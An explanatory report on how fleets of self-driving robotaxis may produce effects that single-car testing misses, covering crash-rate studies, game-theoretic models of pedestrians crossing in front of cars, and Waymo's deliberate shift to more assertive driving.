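# How large fleets of self-driving cars can produce effects that no single car's tests reveal, including streets that people can no longer cross on foot

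## What testing a single self-driving car can and cannot show

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), drives itself, with no person responsible for steering or braking. Its onboard software uses sensor data to detect the road and the vehicles and people nearby, predict where those vehicles and people will go next, and choose a path. Engineers rank driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped city. Level 5, which would cover every road in every condition, does not exist yet. Most Level 4 cars that the public encounters are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers and belong to centrally run fleets. Every car in a fleet normally runs the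 same software.

Companies and regulators mostly judge self-driving cars one at a time. But traffic depends on how many drivers and pedestrians act together, so a car that passes every test can still contribute to a jam, a blocked junction or a street that people can no longer cross on foot. How much this matters depends partly on the number of self-driving cars.

### How many robotaxis there are

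Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and relays a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo now serves 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

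Waymo does not publish how many cars it runs in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. That is about 1.4 cars per square kilometre of service area in San Francisco and 3 in Los Angeles. Residents there see robotaxis all day, but human drivers still account for nearly all of the traffic.

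The largest Chinese operators are harder to compare. Baidu (2026) reports that its service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (about 21 million miles) in the third quarter, but it gives no fleet size. Waymo added some 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* gives its target as 3,500 cars in 20 cities by the end of the year.

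### How a company decides that a car is ready

Before a car carries passengers without a human driver, its developer collects several kinds of evidence. In a scenario test, engineers stage a difficult situation, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and check whether the car copes. Simulation repeats such situations cheaply and at large scale. *Pony AI* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Pony.ai's managers speak of billions of virtual miles. The car then drives on real roads with a trained employee supervising at the wheel.

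Companies can also use simulation to test how their software would have handled real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist.

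All this goes into a safety case, a formal, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo (2026) has published the acceptance criteria that a new version must meet. After release, crash rates per mile serve as a check on the argument.

This approach, called single-vehicle testing, judges one AV by its own conduct and takes the behaviour of others as given. The crashes in the Chandler reconstructions happened when everyone was dealing with human drivers. A more elaborate simulator can let other road users react to the AV, but a modeller has to decide how they react, and will usually draw on how people behave now. No one has recorded the habits a town would pick up after two years with thousands of robotaxis.

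### What the crash rates show

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study that started from the crash reports that self-driving car companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, for 2021 to 2024. These reports are hard to compare with records of human crashes because companies report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, while people fail to report about half of all their crashes and a third of those with injuries.

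The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or there was no real crash, which left 736 crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

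Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

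Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, and another team might decide differently. Any error probably makes Waymo look worse in comparison with human drivers, who often don't report crashes that they should. A more serious limit is that the rate covers only one company. Cruise, a competitor in those years, had 50 crashes that passed the same filter, but neither it nor the others disclosed their miles, so nobody can tell whether 50 is a high number. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

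Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It uses a peer-reviewed method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. On this basis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes a 92% reduction for pedestrian injury crashes, from an earlier edition of the figures.

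| Crashes with an injury, by type | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. However, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims even than recent models driven by people. The data also come from mapped city streets, mostly in places with mild weather, and exclude freeways. None of these limitations looks big enough to overturn the main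 result. For pedestrians, the advantage would disappear only if the human benchmark were too high by a factor of thirteen.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving car safety, told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive about a billion miles before anyone knew how fatalities would turn out. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

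About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, and Americans drive some 3.2 trillion miles a year, which is a little over one death per 100 million miles. That average includes rural roads and freeways, so the right figure for city streets is different. At the national rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. When three deaths are expected, one or none will occur by chance nearly one time in five, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence of greater safety. With so few deaths expected, a single one can also change the measured rate a lot. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 case in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car struck him and drove off. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

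### Effects that no single car produces

A multi-agent effect is an outcome that several decision-makers produce by interacting and that none of them produces alone. Self-driving cars can produce such effects in four ways. A crash rate per mile doesn't directly measure any of them.

People adapt to self-driving cars, as they would to a commuter who always brakes to let others merge. Once regular users of the road recognised the commuter's car, drivers who used to wait their turn would start cutting in ahead of it. The trip would take longer, even though the commuter drove exactly as before. Crash statistics would not change, because there would be no collisions, and a driving examiner riding along would find nothing to correct.

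A street that nobody dares to cross has a pedestrian injury rate of zero, because people who give up on crossing cannot get hurt there. Nothing suggests that this explains Waymo's 93% figure, and it would be strange if it did at one to three cars per square kilometre. But the figure measures injuries, not pedestrian access, which is whether people on foot can reach and cross a street without fear or an unreasonable wait or detour.

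Cars also react to other cars. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor sometimes step aside in the same direction, then both step back and block each other again. Two cars with the same software are more prone to this than two strangers, because the same rule tends to give both cars the same response. Such a standoff involves no collision. If it leads two human drivers further back to run into each other, that crash is left out of Waymo's comparison, which includes only crashes involving contact with a Waymo. This criterion is fair, because police data on human drivers work the same way, but it leaves the knock-on effects uncounted.

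Identical cars can fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. Suppose a school has thirty buses, and each fails to start on one morning in thirty. If the failures are independent, about one bus is missing on a typical day and a spare covers it. If all thirty share a part that fails in hard frost, every bus runs on twenty-nine mornings out of thirty, and on the other none start and the school closes. Each bus's failure rate and the fleet's average are the same in both cases. Robotaxis share software, maps and remote assistance, the off-site staff who answer requests for guidance from cars that are stuck or uncertain. A power cut in San Francisco stopped many robotaxis at once.

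The last way is that small effects add up. Two hundred parents who each stop at the kerb for a minute between 8:20 and 8:30 to drop a child at school fill the street, though any one of them alone would harm nobody. Dividing crashes by miles conceals this kind of effect, because if trips double and each is as safe as before, crashes and miles both double and the rate stays the same.

Any of these effects may still cause a collision, which will be counted, but the delay, blockage or abandoned walk itself will not be. In March 2026, after a driverless Waymo had blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting, The Verge pointed out that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles seldom appear in the reports that companies must send to the federal government. Koopman has likewise complained that safety dashboards play down traffic jams and odd cases.

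Regulators sometimes act without waiting for a collision. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. The state cited an imminent hazard. Waymo answered that its recent encounters with construction zones on that freeway had involved no injuries or collisions, which does not contradict the state's claim. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market and went back to testing on freeways with staff behind the wheel.

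### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the same point about AI systems in general. It argues that developers build and test these systems in isolation although they will soon interact, and that making each one safe will not necessarily address the risks from their interaction. Errors that are tolerable in one system may compound across a network. Systems may fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal, and systems that each serve their own user faithfully may come into conflict if the users' interests differ. The report draws on real events, earlier research and new experiments, including one on coordination between drivers.

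Suppose a test establishes that a driving policy π is safe against D, the range of behaviour that other road users show today. A company then installs π in ten thousand cars. The other road users now include copies of π and people who have grown used to π, and together they behave in some new way, D(π). More miles of testing against D will not show whether π is safe against D(π) or whether it leaves the street usable.

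The phrase "in isolation" is too strong for robotaxis. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people, and in San Francisco they meet one another constantly, so their crash record already reflects a good deal of interaction at today's fleet size. The argument is stronger for the effects of the fivefold growth Waymo plans, and for outcomes other than crashes. Hammond and colleagues classify and illustrate what can go wrong, but only evidence from streets, or from good models of them, can show how often it happens there.

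There is good evidence that self-driving cars stop for people in front of them, and this has led to two opposite predictions about pedestrians. One is that pedestrians will learn they can step out whenever they like and will bring the cars to a halt. The other is that companies, street designers and lawmakers will respond with more aggressive cars, barriers and penalties until pedestrians are kept off the streets.

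## Pedestrians who know the car will stop

The prediction that pedestrians will bring self-driving cars to a halt comes mainly from Adam Millard-Ball, then an assistant professor of environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz. His paper "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities" appeared online in October 2016 and in print in 2018. In a short version for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050, and children playing basketball on residential streets, because every car stops for anyone in its way. His reasoning draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

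### The crossing as a game

At a crossing without traffic lights, a pedestrian can step out or wait, and a driver can keep going or yield. Each wants to go first, but neither wants a collision. The times in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Collision | Pedestrian loses nothing, driver loses 8 seconds |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 20 seconds, driver loses nothing | Both lose time |

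An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which both players make a definite choice. In one, the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going, because stepping out would mean a collision and yielding to a waiting pedestrian would only waste the driver's time. In the other, the pedestrian steps out and the driver yields, because the driver would rather lose 8 seconds than hit somebody and the pedestrian has no reason to wait for a car that is stopping.

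The payoffs don't determine which of the two a town ends up with. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points to local custom, citing a street in Rome where residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash. Custom reinforces itself because where pedestrians always wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, so stepping out is more dangerous and pedestrians have more reason to wait.

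Millard-Ball argues that on most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk, distracted or a sociopath. This unreliability gives human drivers an advantage in the game that self-driving cars lack. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* quotes Millard-Ball as saying that such cars are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken". If the car will certainly yield, the "keeps going" column disappears from the table and stepping out is always the better choice. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports that when Millard-Ball put a self-driving car in the human driver's place in the game, the pedestrian crossed and won.

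A company might want its cars to bluff pedestrians a little, but doing so would be a legal risk. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* notes that Volvo and Google had already promised to accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving cars. Evidence that a car had detected a pedestrian and hit them anyway would be very damaging to such a company.

Millard-Ball says pedestrians can cross with impunity only if the car can see them in time and is going slowly enough to stop, a condition that headlines about his paper tend to omit. Under hard braking of about 7 metres per second squared, a car needs some 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 13 metres from 30 mph, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. Even a car that always tries to stop will therefore sometimes fail. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student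 Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Hits Child Near Elementary School*, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, which may well be right.

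### How sure a pedestrian has to be

Suppose that stepping out saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, that she considers a collision as bad as losing 10 million seconds (about 116 days), and that she believes the car will fail to stop with probability q. Stepping out pays if

q × 10,000,000 < 20,

which means that q must be below 0.000002, or 2 in a million. If she thinks that one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, stepping out in front of a human costs her 1,000 seconds on average to save 20. A more cautious person, who puts a collision at a billion seconds, or about 32 years, needs q to be below 2 in 100 million.

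Nobody could learn such a number from experience. A hundred crossings without incident show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100, and showing that it is below 2 in a million would take about 1.5 million crossings. People who start stepping out in front of AVs will do so because they trust the cars from habit, reputation or watching others. That trust could develop well before the evidence justified it, or long after.

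If 200 people an hour cross a street at separate times and each stops the cars for 8 seconds, the cars stand still for 1,600 of the 3,600 seconds, or 44% of the hour. On a quiet street, the traffic might still get through in the remaining 56%, but on a street already near its capacity, the queue would grow throughout the hour. At 450 such crossings an hour, the cars wouldn't move at all.

Most of this delay arises because people cross one at a time. Ten people who cross together hold up the cars for little longer than one does, and a traffic light that stopped the cars for 20 seconds in every 90 would take up only 22% of the hour, however many people used it. Each pedestrian who steps out saves 20 seconds, but if five cars have to wait, their occupants lose at least 40 seconds in total, which the pedestrian has no reason to consider. An examiner who scored the car on each of the 200 encounters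 separately would pass it every time.

### Three futures

Millard-Ball derives three possible futures from the game. In the first, pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like and cars can only crawl through city centres. Cars drop their passengers at the edge of the centre, and walking becomes faster than driving. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and parents let their children play in the street. Millard-Ball would like planners to encourage this with designs such as the Dutch woonerf, a shared street where pedestrians have priority over cars. Riding in a car would be less pleasant, and UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing it to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

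In the second future, which he calls the regulatory response, governments keep traffic moving with fences and jaywalking enforcement. In the third, travellers decide that AVs are too slow and keep driving themselves, even though they could answer email or watch a film in an AV.

The third future would tend to prevent the first, because people who keep driving also keep pedestrians wary. A city could settle somewhere in between, with enough human drivers to make pedestrians hesitate, but less than they did before AVs. Millard-Ball thought that none of the three might wholly prevail and that the result would depend on planners and lawmakers as well as on technology. His model is useful for identifying who has an incentive to do what, but it contains no measurements of how people behave around AVs. When he described it for *Driving Change*, he had not yet stepped out in front of an AV himself,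 because he always noticed them a bit too late.

### The freezing robot and Sequential Chicken

In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a similar difficulty, the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd stays where it is because its software finds no path it rates as safe. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) applies the term to a vehicle that people have learned to exploit. An AV that always stops for anyone in front of it will never move in a busy place if everyone there takes advantage of that.

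*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed a solution called Sequential Chicken, which turns the single choice at the kerb into a series of choices. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose at the same moment to go SLOW (one square) or FAST (two squares). They cannot swerve, stop completely or signal to each other. Every turn adds to their delay, and if both are within the last two squares at the same time, both suffer a large loss, U_crash. The model expresses this loss in seconds, as the delay a person would accept to avoid it.

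Let y be the number of squares that the car has left, x the number that the pedestrian has left and t the turn. The value v(y, x, t) is the result that each player can expect if both play as well as possible from there. It equals the equilibrium value of a small game with four possible outcomes:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Car SLOW | v(y − 1, x − 1, t + 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2, t + 1) |
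| Car FAST | v(y − 2, x − 1, t + 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2, t + 1) |

The value of a position depends on the values of the four positions that could come next, and each of those depends on the positions after it. Both players always move forward, so every sequence of positions ends in a safe passage or a collision. The values of those endings are known, so a computer starts there and works backwards to calculate the value of each earlier position.

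When the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the meeting point, the solution is for each to choose a speed at random, with certain odds. If the pedestrian knew that the car would slow down, she would go FAST every time, and the car would go FAST every time if she were certain to slow down. Far from the meeting point, each rarely yields, because there is still time for the other to do so. The probability of yielding rises towards one half as they get closer. It is close to one half when each has three squares left, because they will then collide if they both choose the same speed. Once one has slowed and the other has not, the one in front goes first.

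There is still a small chance that neither the car nor the pedestrian yields in time. Fox and colleagues found that when each can read the other's intentions only from their positions, the best strategy for each must include some probability of a collision. This risk gives the pedestrian a reason to yield. If the car's software removes it entirely, the pedestrian can go first every time.

Camara and Fox accept that nobody should program a car to hit people occasionally, and point out that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. But the equations also work if the car imposes a smaller penalty more often. They mention horns and jets of water, and have studied a subtler penalty, driving close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. That work draws on proxemics, the study of personal space, whose founder, Edward Hall, put the edge of a person's personal zone at 1.2 metres.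 They say that engineers have almost no precedent for a machine designed to harm the public, even slightly, and that its legal status is unclear.

The aim is also a problem, because this method keeps cars moving by making people slightly afraid of them, and pedestrian access includes being able to cross without fear. That might be reasonable for a delivery robot stuck in a crowd, but on a city street it would bring back some of the intimidation that Millard-Ball hoped AVs would remove.

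### The 2026 experiment

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested Sequential Chicken for the first time with a real AV and human subjects. Their vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one person and is based on an earlier design built on a mobility scooter. For safety, they limited it to 0.2 metres per second, or about 0.7 kilometres an hour. To slow the pedestrians in proportion, they told participants to put one foot in every floor tile, which cut walking speed by a factor of about 3.5. A safety passenger held down a switch and could cut the motors by letting go. They told participants about the passenger and said that if the passenger had to abort a crossing, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

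Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. A camera on the vehicle tracked the person approaching from the right, and software estimated when the person and the vehicle would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would clear that point before the other arrived, the vehicle kept its speed. Otherwise, the software played Sequential Chicken, choosing between full and half speed every half-second and treating a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

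Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and the car would have collided at their current speeds. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the car in 43%. In 150 of them the pedestrian slowed down immediately. Almost no pedestrians had yielded four metres from the meeting point, but nearly all did as the distance shrank, unless the car yielded first. This rise in yielding closely matched the model's curve when Soni and Fox set the penalty for a collision to 3 seconds. The match was worse within the last metre, where the model predicts roughly even odds of yielding and pedestrians nearly always yielded, but few encounters got that far.

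The 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a street. The experimenter started the car closer to the meeting point after each crossing that the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. Soni and Fox did this to produce as many close contests as possible, but it also pushes the score towards an even split.

Taken literally, the figure of 3 seconds means that people would accept a collision to avoid a slightly longer wait. Soni and Fox suggest that participants knew that such a slow vehicle was unlikely to hurt them and that someone would stop it anyway. The model also counts a near miss in the same square as a collision, so the figure may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle very close. Earlier experiments by the same group support the view that the figure depends on the setting. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, avoiding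 a collision was also worth around 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could run into the participant, avoiding a collision was worth nearly infinite time.

The safety passenger made three emergency stops. The people involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing whether the passenger would react, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Soni and Fox consider this a flaw in the data, but it also illustrates Millard-Ball's argument on a small scale, because some participants acted more aggressively when they had a guarantee that the vehicle would stop.

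The trials show that Sequential Chicken can run on a real vehicle and that, at a very slow pace, a simple model describes how people give way. They don't show how people would treat a full-sized car at 30 kilometres an hour. They also don't test the freezing problem, because the car played the game throughout. A test would need a second car that always yielded, and enough crossings for people to learn the difference. The model also gives both players the same penalty for a collision, although a pedestrian has much more to lose. And people may not play equilibrium strategies at all. Kalantari and colleagues (2023) found that human drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals did not behave as the standard equilibrium concept, the Nash equilibrium, would predict.

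### Whether people cross more boldly in front of AVs

Most of the evidence comes from virtual reality, where people can make dangerous mistakes without getting hurt. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) covers 31 studies. In 22 of them the car could either yield or drive on, and in only five did it slow down in every trial. Researchers usually vary the car's behaviour because participants who expect it to stop every time may step out at once instead of acting cautiously. That reason is sound, but it means that most of these experiments were designed to prevent the adaptation this section is about.

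*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) reports the most direct result. Some cars showed a yellow signal, which meant that the car had detected the pedestrian and would stop if they entered the road. Participants immediately stepped out and took the right of way, and they waited less than they did without a signal. When the researchers added groups of cars with a blue signal, which meant that they would not stop, people waited longer both at the kerb and in the middle of the road. Participants were responding to the meaning of the signals, and a minority of cars that would not stop was enough to make them cautious again.

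Trust in AVs seems to grow with exposure. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), people viewed AVs more favorably and trusted them more after encountering them in virtual reality, though those who crossed aggressively changed their views less. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated truck convoys. On average, participants let about five gaps pass and accepted one of 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk influenced their decisions most, and those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that some pedestrians expect AVs always to yield and so act aggressively.

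Some pedestrians become more careful instead. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), which used virtual crossings modelled on small Korean streets, several participants did so because they could not see a driver and so could not tell whether the car would yield. One waved and tried to make eye contact. Others said they took more risks, such as crossing without looking, except when the vehicle was large. Both reactions make sense for people encountering a self-driving car for the first time. The cautious participants might relax after a few months of seeing the cars stop, but a laboratory session is too short to test this.

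Developers can build some of this adaptation into their simulators. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated pedestrians by trial and error to balance safety, waiting and effort. In traffic that yielded more, these pedestrians crossed more directly and took less evasive action, without being programmed to. A company could use such a model to estimate how its cars would perform among people used to them, though the accuracy would depend on how well the model matched real people's preferences.

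There is little evidence from real streets, and no systematic count from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of other cars. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that a man stood in front of a Waymo carrying a woman while it was at a red light, left, and came back with another man. Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare". Cases like this confirm that a person can hold a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it, but they don't show that ordinary pedestrians cross more often. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* describes a man in Phoenix strolling against the signal in front of a Waymo, but the scene is imaginary.

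One side effect of yielding to pedestrians may be that cars get hit from behind. In 2016 Millard-Ball said that in almost all collisions involving Google's cars, a driver had run into the back of one after it unexpectedly stopped for a pedestrian. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, but in only six of those was the Waymo yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. If people now step out in front of Waymos much more often, this has not caused many serious crashes of this kind.

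### Where the assumptions hold

Millard-Ball's prediction holds only if pedestrians can recognise an AV or very few human drivers are left. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his caveat that during a slow rollout people may not know which kind of car is approaching, and may wait to make sure it has seen them. This is less of an obstacle for today's robotaxis than he expected. Waymo's cars carry conspicuous sensors, and Waymo (2024) describes icons on the roof dome that show pedestrians when the car is yielding to them. This helps people cross safely, but it also removes the doubt that would deter someone from exploiting the car. AVs will become harder to recognise if manufacturers start hiding the sensors inside ordinary-looking cars.

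If pedestrians cannot tell AVs from cars with human drivers, even a small share of human drivers can deter them from stepping out. Suppose AVs always stop and human drivers fail to stop one time in 10,000. The pedestrian who needed q to be below 2 in a million would then step out only if fewer than 2% of the cars had human drivers. Even where AVs are easy to recognise, one that stops protects the pedestrian only in its own lane. A human driver may be coming the other way, or may pull out to get around the stopped car. Human drivers still make up nearly all of the traffic in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which is enough to rule out pedestrian supremacy there for now.

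Pedestrians' boldness around robotaxis could also become dangerous in traffic that includes human drivers. Researchers writing in Autonomous Vehicle International warned that the long transition to self-driving cars might create new kinds of crash that nobody yet understands well. Someone used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might do the same in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone. That crash would count toward the crash rate for human drivers, making robotaxis look safer by comparison.

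The assumption that the car will always stop has held up least well. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, repeatedly tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes his finding that Waymos stopped for him about three times in ten. Sticking a foot out worked only sometimes, but he could make them stop by darting into the street. According to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, he recorded more than a dozen in one week that did not stop. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a person will cross.

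This is one man at one crosswalk, but his experience points to a weakness in both predictions. The cars would presumably have braked if he had walked in front of them, but they went first whenever their software predicted that he would wait. Cars that drive this way don't freeze, because most people do wait. They also give priority to people who dart out over those who stand at the kerb as they were taught to, which disadvantages older people and parents with pushchairs, who cannot dart. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive, as The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported.

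## Robotaxis that learned to drive more assertively

Until 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a reputation for being too polite. When two cars reach a four-way stop together, the more assertive driver usually goes first. Katherine Bindley, who covered the cars for The Wall Street Journal, says a Waymo would always let the other driver go, in the NPR interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (KRWG, 2025). The Journal describes a regular passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, who would not take a Waymo downtown. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

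This polite driving did not immediately make pedestrians bolder. Fortune (2023) quotes a man who found the empty cars disconcerting because he could not make eye contact to confirm that they had seen him. When a Tech Brew (2023) reporter took five rides in June 2023, pedestrians and drivers kept well clear of the car, apparently unsure whether it would slow down for a crosswalk.

By the middle of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving differently. SFist (2025) summarizes a San Francisco Chronicle ride-along with William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who had been documenting the change and saw much more anticipation and assertiveness. For example, Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing, as impatient human drivers do. In December, The Wall Street Journal described a Waymo that went through a four-way stop alongside the car in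 the next lane to avoid waiting its turn. Police in nearby San Bruno had pulled over another for an illegal U-turn. Marc Schreiber told the paper that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

Waymo confirms that it made the change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Crossing a double yellow line is illegal, but so is obstructing traffic, and a human driver would cross the line to get around the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick said that Waymo designs them to respect the rules of the road, but he would not discuss particular violations.

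David Margines, another Waymo product director, told the Chronicle that a second reason was that passengers would arrive a bit sooner. He also said the company's data showed that the more human style was safer. SFist had not seen that data, and nobody outside Waymo knows exactly what changed in the software.

### Fowler's crosswalk

The best-known test of how Waymos treat pedestrians is older than these reports. Geoffrey Fowler published it in The Washington Post at the end of December 2024, when the cars were still known for courteous driving. He tested them at a marked crosswalk on his way to work and to the park where he took his children. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* reports a speed limit of 35 mph there and quotes Fowler saying that Waymos cut him off even when he was stuck on the small median halfway across.

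Fowler would take one step into the crosswalk, stop, and look at the approaching Waymo while filming it. He did this more than 20 times, in heavy and light traffic, alone and with another person. Only about three cars in ten stopped, and he never worked out why those cars stopped and the others didn't.

Twenty attempts are too few to give a precise rate. If six cars out of 20 stop, the true share at that crosswalk could be from about 15% to 50%. Fowler also chose a crosswalk where he already had a problem, and friends told him that Waymos were too careful on quiet streets. Most importantly, he didn't publish a matching count for human drivers, though Pixel Envy remarks that many of them drove straight through the same crosswalk in his video. The test therefore cannot show whether Waymos were better or worse than the cars around them. It does show that Waymos often went first when a person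 was standing in the road in front of them at a marked crosswalk, waiting to see what they would do.

Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and also consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. According to Slashdot, the company added that a car might not stop if the cars next to it were not yielding. This makes sense for safety, because a car that stops protects a pedestrian only in its own lane.

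Relying on forward motion is harder to defend. A careful person steps off the kerb and then pauses to check that the car is stopping, as Fowler did. Software that relies on forward motion may treat the pause as a decision to wait. The car then goes, although the pedestrian stopped only because the car had not yet slowed down.

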